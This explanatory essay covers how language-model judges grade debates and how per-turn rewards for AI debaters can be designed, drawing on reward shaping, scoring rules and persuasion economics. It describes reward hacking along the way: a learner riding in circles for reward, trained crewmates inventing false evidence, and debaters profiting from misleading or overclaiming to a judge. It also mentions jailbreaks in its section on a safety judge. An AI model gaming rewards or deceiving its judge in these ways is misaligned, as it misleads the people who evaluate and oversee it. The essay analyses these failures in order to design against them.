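In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested how closely language models' grades for speeches match people's. They used 631 opening speeches on 76 topics, averaging about 614 words, that IBM researchers had collected to evaluate Project Debater, a system built to debate humans. Human experts had delivered 152 of the speeches, and automated methods had produced the other 479, some by combining arguments that people had written. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 by how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech in support of the topic. Sternlicht and colleagues then gave 23 models much the same instructions.

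The study measured agreement between models and human raters using weighted kappa and Kendall's tau-c. Weighted kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, with partial credit for near misses. For each pair of human raters with at least 50 speeches in common, the study replaced one rater with a model and checked whether agreement rose or fell. Kendall's tau-c compares a model's ranking of all the speeches with the ranking given by the average human scores.

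The measures can give different results. If people give three speeches 5, 4 and 3, and a model gives them 4, 3 and 2, the model's order is right but every score is one point too low. Similarly, of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, the one with 8 billion parameters had the better kappa because its scores were spread more like human scores, but the one with 70 billion ranked the speeches better.

Measured by kappa, some models agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did slightly better. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly. But size and general ability did not guarantee good results. OpenAI's o3, a leading reasoning model at the time, lagged behind on the ranking measure. Asking models to justify their scores slightly improved most of the larger ones and made some of the smaller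 ones worse.

The strong models were also harsher than people, mostly towards machine-made speeches. The largest Qwen model gave speeches by human experts an average score of about 4, much as the human raters did. It gave speeches written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points lower than the human raters did.

Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models may be more decisive and so exaggerate the gap between good and bad speeches. They also point out that averaging fifteen people's ratings smooths out individual extremes. That could explain why one model looks harsh, since one harsh person would also stand out against the average. It doesn't explain as well why strong judges from several companies scored the same speeches harshly. The human ratings can't settle whether the people or the models were right about GPT-2's speeches.

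When a grader is used only to pick the better of two speeches, harshness does no harm if it applies equally to both. Harshness matters more when a designer sets a pass mark or adds the grade to other numbers in a reward.

Sternlicht and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and the strongest model judges from several companies rated them above the human experts' speeches. Some of that lead may arise because the human speeches were transcripts of people talking, while GPT-4.1 wrote text to be read.

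The benchmark covers only part of a debate judge's work. Every speech is an opening speech, so a model can score well without detecting when a speaker has ignored an objection or misquoted an opponent. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the poor results of some are weak evidence about the judges available in late 2026.

### Grading speech by speech

A model that judges a whole debate can read the transcript once and name a winner. Sternlicht and colleagues describe an alternative, Debatrix, which Jingcong Liang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Debatrix evaluates the debate one speech at a time, using its own analysis of the earlier speeches instead of rereading them.

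Debatrix was partly a workaround for models' difficulty with long transcripts. That reason has weakened, because current models can read eight seven-minute speeches, or roughly ten thousand words, in one go. Reading in sequence still lets a judge assess each speech without being influenced by what happened later, much like WSDC's advice to value each speech in its own bubble. A judge that reads everything at once may let the eighth speech affect its assessment of the third. The notes from reading in sequence also show where the judge's opinion changed.

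However, the notes can omit details that matter later. Suppose Alice asks Bob when he plans to travel, Bob gives a date, and the judge writes down only that neither side advanced an argument. Two turns later, Alice says that the expedited passport can't arrive by that date. A judge with the full transcript can check what Bob said, but one with only the notes has to rely on Alice's account. An early misreading can also affect the verdict, because the judge never returns to the original words. Keeping the transcript available alongside the notes would avoid both problems, but the judge would have more to read.

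### A critic and a defender

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) use a graded verdict in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* to decide whether a model's answer to a harmful request is unsafe. People try to get unsafe answers with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

The system first looks for clear refusals, which it can mark as safe. For other answers, it picks the five safety considerations most relevant to the case and strips out meaningless text. A critic then argues that the answer is unsafe, and a defender offers more innocent readings or counter-evidence. Both must address the same five considerations, because small models tend to lose track of the subject in a long exchange. The debate can end early if the two sides agree on the level of risk or start repeating themselves. A judge then reads the exchange and returns an explanation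 and a risk score out of ten. The system converts the score into a five-level label and a yes-or-no label.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on 11,100 answers with human safety labels. They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with those labels, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's GPT-4o, judging directly with the same rubric, reached 0.76. The table compares the critic-and-defender system with JailJudge, an earlier multi-agent judge, when both run on the same small models. The costs use prices from July and August 2025.

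| Underlying model | JailJudge, kappa | Critic and defender, kappa | Critic and defender, cost as a share of GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.52 | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.64 | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 45% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.55 | 0.73 | 46% |

With the largest of these models, the system came close to GPT-4o at less than half the cost. A few rounds of debate produced most of the gain. The comparison with JailJudge doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the argument between critic and defender, because the two systems also differ in other ways.

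GPT-4o's result may also slightly overstate how well it grades. Lin and colleagues sent an answer for a second human review when the scores from the first human reviewer, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model were more than two points apart. The second reviewers didn't see the models' scores. But if both models made the same mistake as the first reviewer, the answer was less likely to get a second review, and any such mistake left in the labels counts in GPT-4o's favour.

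### What the grades measure

In Lin and colleagues' system, the judge's score is meant to match the score that human reviewers gave the answer outside the debate. If the defender persuades the judge to give a 3 when the reviewers gave an 8, researchers can count that as an error. The reviewers can also be wrong, but they scored the answer itself rather than how well anyone argued about it.

The people who rated IBM's speeches were asked whether each was a good speech for its side, and a speech can be good even if its side is mistaken. A model that matched their ratings perfectly would have learned what they consider a good speech, but its scores would not show which side of a motion was right.

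Competition rules deliberately widen the gap. WUDC bars judges from using specialist knowledge or completing an argument that a speaker left unfinished, so that the contest is fair between teams. Suppose Bob forgets to mention the expedited passport service, but the judge knows about it from working in a passport office. A competition judge has to ignore that knowledge and put Alice ahead, even though a traveller who knew about the service should book the flight to Bali.

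## How can penalties, progress and credibility be combined into a score for each turn?

Competition judges mostly score a speech as a whole, and WUDC's judges fit those scores to a ranking they have already agreed. Training an AI debater can call for a number for each turn. Three of the judge's tasks can each supply part of it: enforcing the rules, tracking who is ahead and estimating what to believe. No standard formula combines the three. The one below is an illustration assembled from pieces that researchers have mostly studied separately:

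turn score = progress − penalties + *w* × accuracy

Progress is the change in the judge's probability that the speaker's side is right. Penalties are deductions for violations. Accuracy is a score for any probabilities the speaker stated that the judge has been able to check, and the weight *w* sets how much it counts. Credibility affects the score through progress, because it determines how far a statement moves the judge, and through the accuracy term, which gives debaters a reason to state probabilities that deserve belief.

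Researchers already use composite scores to train single agents that search for information. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025), a model judge gives an intermediate turn +0.1 for the correct format or −0.2 for an incorrect one, and +0.3 if the search found something relevant. On these two criteria, a badly formatted turn that finds something relevant scores 0.1, the same as a well-formatted turn that finds nothing relevant. Any composite score determines how much one criterion can make up for another, so designers should work out the trade-offs in theirs.

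### Progress as a change in belief

Suppose two debaters disagree about how many prime numbers are below 10. Side A correctly says four, and side B says five. The judge starts undecided and gives a new probability that A is right after every turn.

| Turn | Probability for A | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | |
| 1. A lists 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| 2. B says that A left out 9 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
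| 3. A points out that 9 is 3 × 3 | 0.90 | +0.45 |
| 4. B says that A left out 1 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The last turn hurts B because the judge remembers that 1 doesn't count as a prime.

The changes add up to the final belief minus the starting belief. If *p*₀ is the starting probability and *p*₄ the final one, the sum is (*p*₁ − *p*₀) + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) + (*p*₃ − *p*₂) + (*p*₄ − *p*₃). The intermediate probabilities cancel, which leaves *p*₄ − *p*₀, or 0.45.

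That total has to be divided between the debaters. If each gets credit only for its own turns, A earns 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65 and B earns 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. B has lost the debate badly but still ends with a positive score, because it gains 0.25 for misleading the judge about 9 and loses nothing when A corrects the mistake. Both sides could even raise their scores by repeating this exchange. Each time B misleads the judge by 0.25 and A reverses the effect, both earn 0.25 even though the debate has made no progress.

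Subtracting every change in one side's score from the other side's score removes this net gain. A then gets +0.45 in total and B gets −0.45. B still gains 0.25 when it brings up 9, but it loses more than that on the next turn.

The totals are now right, but B's false claim still has a positive score. One remedy is to score a turn only after the opponent has replied. B's claim about 9 then takes A's probability from 0.70 to 0.90, so it scores −0.20. This would also fix the problem with Bob's "Bali", which only had to hold up until Alice spoke. However, A's honest list of primes now scores −0.05, because B's reply briefly fooled the judge. Adding all the later changes to each turn's score is fairer to A, whose first turn then gets +0.45, while B's claim about 9 gets −0.25. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) credits the turns of a search agent in roughly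 this way, but gives later rewards less weight.

For a debate that starts at even odds, each debater's turn scores add up to half of what it would receive under a known proposal. When abramdemski (2020) asked on the AI Alignment Forum *How should AI debate be judged?*, Vanessa Kosoy suggested that the judge state a probability that each debater's answer is correct, and that each debater receive its own probability minus the other's. That gives A 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and B −0.90, twice the totals above.

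Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used changes in belief as a reward in a version of the game Among Us, where four crewmates try to identify one imposter. After each message, the researchers asked every surviving crewmate whom they would vote out. A crewmate's reward for speaking was the total change in the probability that the others put on the real imposter, and an imposter's reward was the negative of that change. Crewmates trained both with this reward and to predict the imposter directly won twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's own rewards. Most of the gain came from the prediction training rather than the speaking reward.

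The crewmates also made up evidence against the imposter. They were rewarded for moving listeners towards the truth, so a false sighting that convinced everyone of the right culprit earned as much as a real one. In a debate the incentive is worse, because B earns progress by moving the judge towards "five".

If the right answer were known, a designer could reward movement towards it instead. Economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rules do this for forecasters who take turns revising a shared probability. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes a version in which a trader who changes the probability of the eventual outcome from *p* to *p*′ receives a multiple of log(*p*′/*p*). With natural logarithms, this rule gives A about 1.03 and B about −0.39 in the prime example. But it would also train B to argue for "four", and the judge would no longer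 hear an opposing case.

Rewarding traders for moving towards the truth can still make it worthwhile for them to mislead others first and correct them later. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains that this depends on how the traders' pieces of information are related. If the pieces are independent draws given the true outcome, they partly substitute for each other. A trader then does best to use its own information straight away, and truthful betting is an equilibrium. If the pieces are worth more in combination, a trader may gain by bluffing until it can use both its own information and the other traders'.

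### Potential-based reward shaping

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported the same kind of problem in a program they had trained to ride a bicycle towards a goal. They had rewarded it for driving towards the goal but had not punished it for driving away, so it gained reward by riding in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) uses this case in lecture slides to introduce the standard solution, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999).

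Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Ng, Harada and Russell assign every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add this reward whenever the learner moves from state *s* to state *s*′:

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. By the theorem, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal with the extra rewards exactly when it is optimal without them. This is because the discounted extra rewards cancel along any path, just as the judge's intermediate probabilities did, and leave only −Φ of the starting state, so every policy's expected total shifts by the same amount.

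The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The potential depends only on the state. In a debate, the state has to include everything that affects what happens next, which usually means the whole transcript.
- The learner receives the extra reward on every transition, with the discount factor in the right place.
- The potential is zero wherever an episode ends.
- If γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach an end. A debate with a turn limit satisfies this.

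Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that this form is necessary unless the designer knows more about the task, because any other extra reward could make a bad policy optimal.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends the theorem to several players, each with its own potential. The shaping reward preserves the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. For this to hold, each debater has to receive the shaping reward on its opponent's turns as well as its own.

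The judge's probability is a natural potential for a debate, but it is rarely zero at the end. Shaping adds a state's potential when the learner arrives and subtracts it on the next move. The last state has no next move, so its potential is never subtracted and stays in the total (*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

If the judge's final probability is the debaters' whole reward, the belief changes spread that reward across the turns, and the leftover needs no correction. If the winner also gets a separate reward, the judge's final opinion counts twice. Suppose the judge starts at 0.5 and A gets 1 for ending above 0.5. If A argues cautiously, the judge always ends at 0.55. If A argues boldly, the judge ends at 1.0 nine times in ten and at 0 otherwise. Cautious arguments win every debate, yet with the belief changes added they score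 only 1.05, while bold arguments average 1.30. Subtracting the judge's last probability at the end makes caution score higher, at 0.50 against 0.40 for boldness.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a learned potential may not be zero at the end, so the designer has to set it to zero there. A model judge's probability is a learned potential. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves the final potential in place, giving up the guarantee in return for a stronger effect on learning speed.

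Discounting can reward a debater for a false claim even after the opponent has reversed its effect on the judge. Suppose the claim raises the judge's belief by 0.3 on turn 1, and the opponent reverses the whole gain on turn 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 and simple differences *p*′ − *p*, the loss counts for only about 0.12, so the debater keeps about 0.18. The formula γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) prevents this by subtracting a little from the debater's score on every turn it holds the lead.

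Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if the potential equals the best total reward the learner can still expect. In a debate, that is closer to the judge's forecast of the final verdict than to the current lead. A judge who expects the passport objection would give Bob little credit for saying "Bali". The formal "in" and "out" labels would make a crude potential because they can flip between extremes on every turn.

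Exact shaping is rare in practice. Wang and colleagues reward a search agent for the change in the log probability it assigns to the known right answer, then normalise these rewards by subtracting the average within a group of attempts. The changes then no longer cancel exactly, and an extra turn that accomplishes nothing can alter the total. *TACO* (2026) uses a potential difference to train models in tool use and also normalises within groups. It describes the theorem as a soundness argument for its method, not a guarantee that covers all of it.

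The gains can still be substantial. *TIPS*, which bases its potential on the probability a teacher model assigns to the correct answer, raised a Qwen 2.5 model's average exact-match score on seven question-answering benchmarks by 11.8 per cent over PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Like the method of Wang and colleagues, *TIPS* requires the correct answer during training, and a debate judge usually doesn't have it.

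### How large a penalty has to be

Unlike reward shaping, a penalty is meant to change which policy is best. It therefore has to be large enough to outweigh what a player gains from a violation, even after accounting for the chance that the violation goes undetected.

Suppose misquoting an opponent adds 0.08 to a debater's chance of winning, and the judge catches it half the time. With a penalty of 0.10, the debater still expects to gain 0.08 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.03 by misquoting. The penalty must exceed 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.16 for misquoting to lower the debater's expected chance of winning. If the judge also disregards any misquotation it catches, the debater keeps the 0.08 only half the time, so any penalty above 0.08 makes misquoting a net loss.

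Judges also penalise innocent debaters by mistake. If an honest turn has a 5 per cent chance of a penalty, misquoting raises that chance by only 45 percentage points, and the penalty has to exceed about 0.18 to deter it. An honest debater then loses about 0.009 per turn, which is tolerable. If the judge catches only 2 per cent of misquotations and wrongly penalises 1 per cent of honest turns, the penalty would have to exceed 8. Honest debaters would then expect to lose 0.08 per turn, as much as a misquotation gains, so the only practical remedy would be better detection.

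A designer can penalize a violation by deducting from the score or by replacing the whole score. Kenton and colleagues do both. They deduct more as the number of words over the limit grows, and they replace the score with −1 if the format is invalid. Deduction suits violations that vary in degree, while replacement suits failures that leave the judge with nothing usable to score. However, replacement affects winning and losing debaters differently.

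Suppose a debater expects 0.60 from an honest debate scored between 0 and 1, and misquoting would raise that to 0.68. If the judge replaces the score with 0 half the time, the average for misquoting falls to 0.34. The penalty is a strong deterrent here because the debater has a lot to lose. But under zero-sum scoring, a debater who expects −0.45 gains by getting caught if the replacement score is −0.20. The replacement score should therefore be lower than any score a debater can get by losing normally.

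To keep the two scores adding up to zero, a designer can give the points one side loses in penalties to its opponent. But the opponent then gains whenever the judge finds a violation, so it has a reason to allege violations that never happened.

### Credibility and Bayes' rule

The progress term is only as accurate as the judge's probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, the judge should update these by multiplying the odds that a statement is true by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the speaker would say it if it were true divided by the chance that the speaker would say it if it were false.

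Suppose an advocate makes a claim 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 60 per cent of the time when it is false. Hearing the claim should multiply the judge's odds that it is true by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so even odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6. If the advocate would make the claim whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the judge's odds should not change. This calculation applies when the judge has only the advocate's word. If the claim comes with evidence that the judge can check, such as the fact that 9 is 3 × 3, the advocate's motives hardly matter.

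Silence can be more informative than speech. The same advocate stays silent 10 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 40 per cent of the time when it is false. If a judge who starts at even odds expects the claim and doesn't hear it, the odds that it is true fall to 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2.

The opponent's response also counts. Suppose an opponent fails to deny true claims 70 per cent of the time and false ones only 20 per cent of the time, a ratio of 3.5. A judge who hears a claim and then no denial should multiply the odds by 1.5 for the claim and by 3.5 for the missing denial, which gives a probability of 0.84. So the traveller can trust Alice's remark about the passport more once Bob has answered without disputing it.

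Multiplying in this way is valid only if each new ratio accounts for what the judge has already heard. An advocate who repeats a claim word for word adds nothing. If the judge applied the ratio of 1.5 again, the estimate would rise from 0.60 to 0.69, and debaters would learn to repeat themselves.

A judge who understands the debaters' habits is also hard to exploit. Starting from even odds, the judge hears the advocate's claim 75 per cent of the time and moves to 0.6, and hears nothing 25 per cent of the time and moves to 0.2, so the average is still 0.5. By the judge's own estimate, a debater can't expect to gain progress just by adopting a more talkative style. This protection disappears if training changes the debaters' habits while the judge keeps using the old ratios.

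Some systems estimate credibility from a track record instead. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) updates each agent's credibility using a judge's rating of how much the agent contributed. The result depends heavily on the judge. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4o mini often gave full marks to incorrect solutions, which severely distorted the contribution scores and the credibility scores based on them.

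### Scoring stated probabilities

Honest debaters are often uncertain, so a scoring system should let them say so without losing. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who tested debate with human participants, give an example of the difficulty in their post *Debate update*. Suppose the honest probability of a claim is 98 per cent and the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. If the debater whose figure is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98 per cent of the time.

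A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, measured in nats. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, an honest debater reports 98%, while an overconfident one might report 99.99%. The overconfident debater scores 0.02 nats more than the honest one if the claim is true, but 5.30 nats less if it is false. On average, overconfidence lowers its score by 0.02 × 5.30 − 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.086 nats. Barnes and Christiano therefore train debaters to maximise their expected score rather than their probability of winning.

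Declaring the best scorer the winner brings back the incentive to misreport, even under a proper scoring rule. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another who believes it is 0.9. If both are truthful, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which by her own estimate is 20 per cent of the time. If she instead reports a probability above 0.9, she expects to win 80 per cent of the time. The winner of a 2017 competition to predict basketball results similarly modelled his rivals' likely entries and searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

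Witkowski and colleagues proved that no deterministic method of choosing a single winner always makes truth-telling strictly best. One alternative, which they credit to Kilgour and Gerchak, gives each forecaster their own score minus the average of the others' scores. With two debaters, one side's gain is the other's loss, as debate requires. In the example from Barnes and Christiano, the honest debater's expected score is +0.086 and the overconfident debater's is −0.086.

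Proper rules differ in how strongly they deter false certainty. The quadratic rule, which subtracts the squared error from 1, is also proper, but under it the overconfident debater loses only about 0.0004 on average. The logarithmic rule is a much stronger deterrent, but it assigns an infinite loss to a debater who says 100 per cent and is wrong, so a training system needs to limit the probabilities that debaters can state.

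All of this assumes that someone can determine whether the claim was true. If the judge decides, the debater does best by reporting the probability that the judge will accept the claim. If a claim is 98 per cent likely to be true, but the judge would accept it only 90 per cent of the time because the proof is hard to follow, the debater's best report is 90 per cent.

### Weights and double counting

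Because progress, penalties and accuracy are on different scales, their weights need to be chosen as carefully as the measures themselves. Belief can rise by at most 1 over a whole debate, while a single overconfident claim can lose more than 5 nats. A designer might set the accuracy weight *w* to 0.1 to stop accuracy from dominating the score. Exaggerating one's confidence to 99.99 per cent would then lower the score by less than 0.009 on average. If a gullible judge moved an extra 0.02 towards debaters who sound certain, they would gain more from overclaiming than they lost. To prevent this, *w* would have to exceed about 0.23, or twice that if the judge could check only half of such claims.

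Changing the weights can also reverse a result. The adjudicator in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* scores each challenge and rebuttal on logic and on ethics, with two weights that add up to 1. Suppose a challenge scores 0.8 on logic and 0.3 on ethics, and the rebuttal scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the rebuttal leads 0.60 to 0.55. With the same scores but a weight of 0.8 on logic, the challenge leads 0.70 to 0.54.

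Wang and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by normalising turn rewards and outcome rewards separately, so that neither dominates just because its numbers are larger. This puts the parts on a common scale but doesn't determine how many units of progress to deduct for a violation. The calculations of gain and detection are a better guide for setting that deduction.

The composite score can also count the same fault more than once. Suppose A exposes a contradiction in B's case and the judge's probability for B falls from 0.70 to 0.55. A penalty of 0.16 for the contradiction would raise B's total loss from 0.15 to 0.31, and if the contradiction involved a stated probability, the accuracy term would add a third deduction. A designer may want the extra deterrence, but should choose it deliberately. One sensible approach is to reserve penalties for violations that don't affect what a careful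 judge believes, such as exceeding a word limit, and for those that the judge often misses.

Rewards for good conduct also need attention because they accumulate. A bonus of 0.1 for every correctly formatted turn adds up to 1.0 after ten turns, even if the turns were pointless. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or delayed endings. It adds that a one-time bonus avoids this accumulation but can still change which course of action the learner prefers.

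### When to score only the end

Correct shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so at most it speeds up learning. In a debate of two or three turns, the verdict already gives fairly specific feedback, and extra readings of the judge's opinion may not be worthwhile.

Those readings are also noisy. If each reading of the judge's probability has a random error of about 0.10, the difference between two readings has an error of about 0.14, which makes a real change of 0.05 very hard to detect. The noise in the intermediate readings cancels out when the turn scores are added up, but it remains in the scores for individual turns, which were the reason for taking the readings. Averaging several readings at each point reduces the noise but requires more calls to the judge.

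A poor potential can also mislead the learner. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the theorem concerns which policies are optimal, not how quickly a learner finds them, and that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must reach a goal without falling into lava. Shaping never makes the lava the best choice, but the paper predicts that it will increase deaths early in training, when the agent still moves almost at random. A debate judge who is easily impressed by opening speeches could likewise teach new debaters to concentrate on openings, even though the final totals don't reward this.

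A change in the judge's belief may not show what a turn contributed to the result. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods for training language models, distinguishes the information a step adds from the difference it causes in the outcome. Alice's question about Bob's travel dates might leave the judge's belief unchanged and still decide the debate. To measure the question's effect, a researcher would rerun the debate many times from just before it, with Alice asking it in some runs and saying something else in others, and compare the final verdicts. Zhang treats a judge's estimate as only a proxy for this effect until someone has checked it against such a comparison.

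Kenton and colleagues get some of the benefit of this comparison while rewarding only the verdict. They keep the debate up to a randomly chosen turn, generate several alternative versions of that turn, and train on the resulting rewards. If one version of Alice's turn leads to better verdicts than the others, training can favour it without estimating who was ahead when she spoke.

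## What rule should a judge commit to when the arguers know more than the judge?

Economists who study debate treat the decision rule as something the judge chooses and announces before anyone speaks. The debaters then choose their best strategies under that rule, and the rule is good if the right side usually wins.

### One persuader and a rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) starts with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants a correct verdict. Both think there is a 30 per cent chance the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and convicts if, given the result, guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

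Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. If the prosecutor learns nothing, the judge always acquits. If he learns the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. But he can get convictions 60 per cent of the time with a less informative investigation, designed to point to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. When the judge sees a guilty result, she knows the defendant is one of these 60, half of whom are guilty, so she is just willing to convict. Including a 31st innocent defendant would make guilt less likely than innocence, and she would acquit them all. The prosecutor's best investigation therefore gives an innocent defendant a guilty result with probability 3/7 and otherwise clears them.

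The judge reasons correctly. Her belief in guilt is 0.5 after a guilty result and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, her starting belief. The prosecutor gains because her verdict switches from acquittal to conviction at 0.5. He loses nothing when her belief falls from 0.3 to 0, since she would have acquitted at 0.3 anyway. If his payoff rose in proportion to her belief, no choice of investigation could raise it on average. This is a reason to reward AI debaters according to the judge's probability instead of a win or loss.

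The investigation doesn't help the judge. She now convicts 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants, whereas without it she would have acquitted 30 guilty ones. If she instead commits to convicting only when guilt is at least 90 per cent likely, the prosecutor can get only about three innocent defendants convicted along with the 30 guilty ones, and her mistakes fall to about three in 100.

But the judge has to keep to that standard even when the evidence makes guilt 60 per cent likely. The stricter standard also works this well only if accurate tests exist. If no available test can raise her belief in guilt above 80 per cent, she will acquit everyone.

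### What silence tells the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can't hide a result, but most debaters can leave things out. A judge can respond by assuming the worst about whatever a speaker doesn't show.

Suppose a seller can prove a product's quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and all five grades are equally common. If buyers took silence to mean average quality, sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show their grades. The silent sellers would then have grades from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so those with a 3 would also want to show theirs. The same reasoning then applies to sellers with a 2, so only those with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing their grade. A buyer who treats silence as a 1 therefore learns every seller's grade, even though sellers would rather hide the bad ones.

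Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between speakers may be unnecessary when the decision-maker reasons in this way. But the decision-maker must also be well informed about the relevant facts and what the speaker wants. For example, a buyer who has never heard of the grading scale won't notice that a grade is missing.

Silence is harder to interpret if the speaker may have nothing to show. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test sometimes gives an inconclusive result. The seller reports high quality when he finds it and otherwise stays silent, so the buyer can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. Suppose half of all products are good and a fifth of tests are inconclusive. Out of 100 sellers, 40 find low quality and 20 find nothing, so 60 stay silent. Ten of those 60 have good products, so a buyer should give a silent seller's product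 a one in six chance of being good. Sellers of bad products benefit from this uncertainty.

Opposed interests can help a judge who lacks this kind of sophistication. In a dispute with two possible verdicts, a fact that hurts one side usually helps the other. If both sides know all the facts and can prove them, each will reveal what the other withholds, so even a judge who takes every statement at face value hears everything. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or eliminate the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. The same can happen when the judge wants to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings, the judge may need both competing speakers and sophisticated scepticism. For example, two competing sellers will both stay silent about a defect their products share if both benefit from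 hiding it.

### Should the judge investigate instead?

A judge could also ignore the parties and look for the facts. Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates with one who listens to two self-interested parties. Listening was strictly better, even when the investigating arbitrator was on average as well informed as the parties.

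A simplified case shows one way this can happen. Alice and Bob are equally likely to be right about a debt. Alice can find proof of the truth 90 per cent of the time and Bob 10 per cent, but each shows it only if it helps their own case. The judge rules for whoever shows proof. If neither does, the judge rules against Alice, because she would normally have had proof if she were right. When Alice is right, she wins 90 per cent of the time, and when Bob is right, he always wins. The judge is therefore right 95 per cent of the time.

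Suppose an investigating judge finds the truth half the time, which is the average of Alice's and Bob's rates. If the judge guesses in the remaining cases, the verdict is right only 75 per cent of the time. Listening to Alice and Bob would also give 75 per cent if each could find proof half the time, so the advantage in this example comes from placing the burden of proof on the better-informed side. Shin's 1997 version similarly reports increasing marginal returns to improving a party's information, but no such effect for an investigating arbitrator.

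Other models are less favourable to adversarial procedure. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) treats the adversarial verdict as an estimate based on each side's most favourable piece of evidence, and the inquisitorial verdict as an average of a sample. The parties have better information but the inquisitor is neutral, and neither procedure is always better. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that adversarial trials achieve a given level of justice at lower social cost. But what a party can spend on investigation depends on personal wealth, so an inquisitorial system in which the state controls all investigative spending may still be preferable.

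Questioning by the other side doesn't necessarily make verdicts more accurate. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a party that can withhold evidence and an opponent who asks questions designed to suggest that it has. These questions sometimes expose a dishonest party and sometimes make an honest one look dishonest. In the paper's main illustration, only the plaintiff can gather evidence, and the court would have found for the plaintiff without cross-examination. Adding cross-examination leaves the probability of a wrong verdict unchanged, but some of the errors that would have favoured the plaintiff now favour the defendant.

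The defendant's lawyer is much like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. Both design a test to tip the verdict, and seeing the result doesn't make the judge more accurate. The prospect of cross-examination also makes the plaintiff less likely to win, so the plaintiff spends less on gathering evidence and verdicts get worse overall. Fluet and Lanzi found that letting the plaintiff's lawyer ask further questions after cross-examination reduces errors for any given amount of evidence. But the plaintiff still has less reason to gather evidence, so whether errors fall overall depends on which effect is stronger.

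### Five considerations, two arguments

Opposed debaters reveal everything only if the judge has time to hear it. Glazer and Rubinstein asked how a listener should decide when five considerations matter but there is time for only two arguments. In one of their examples, an expert has written a report for each weekday saying which of two television channels is better that day, and the channel that wins more days is better overall. Alice argues for channel A and Bob for channel B. Both have read all five reports, but each can quote only those that favour their own channel.

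Each day is equally likely to favour either channel, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely sets of reports. A rule's mistakes are the sets for which the wrong channel wins when both debaters play as well as they can. If the listener could hear three arguments, there would be no mistakes, because the listener could require Alice to quote three favourable reports to win.

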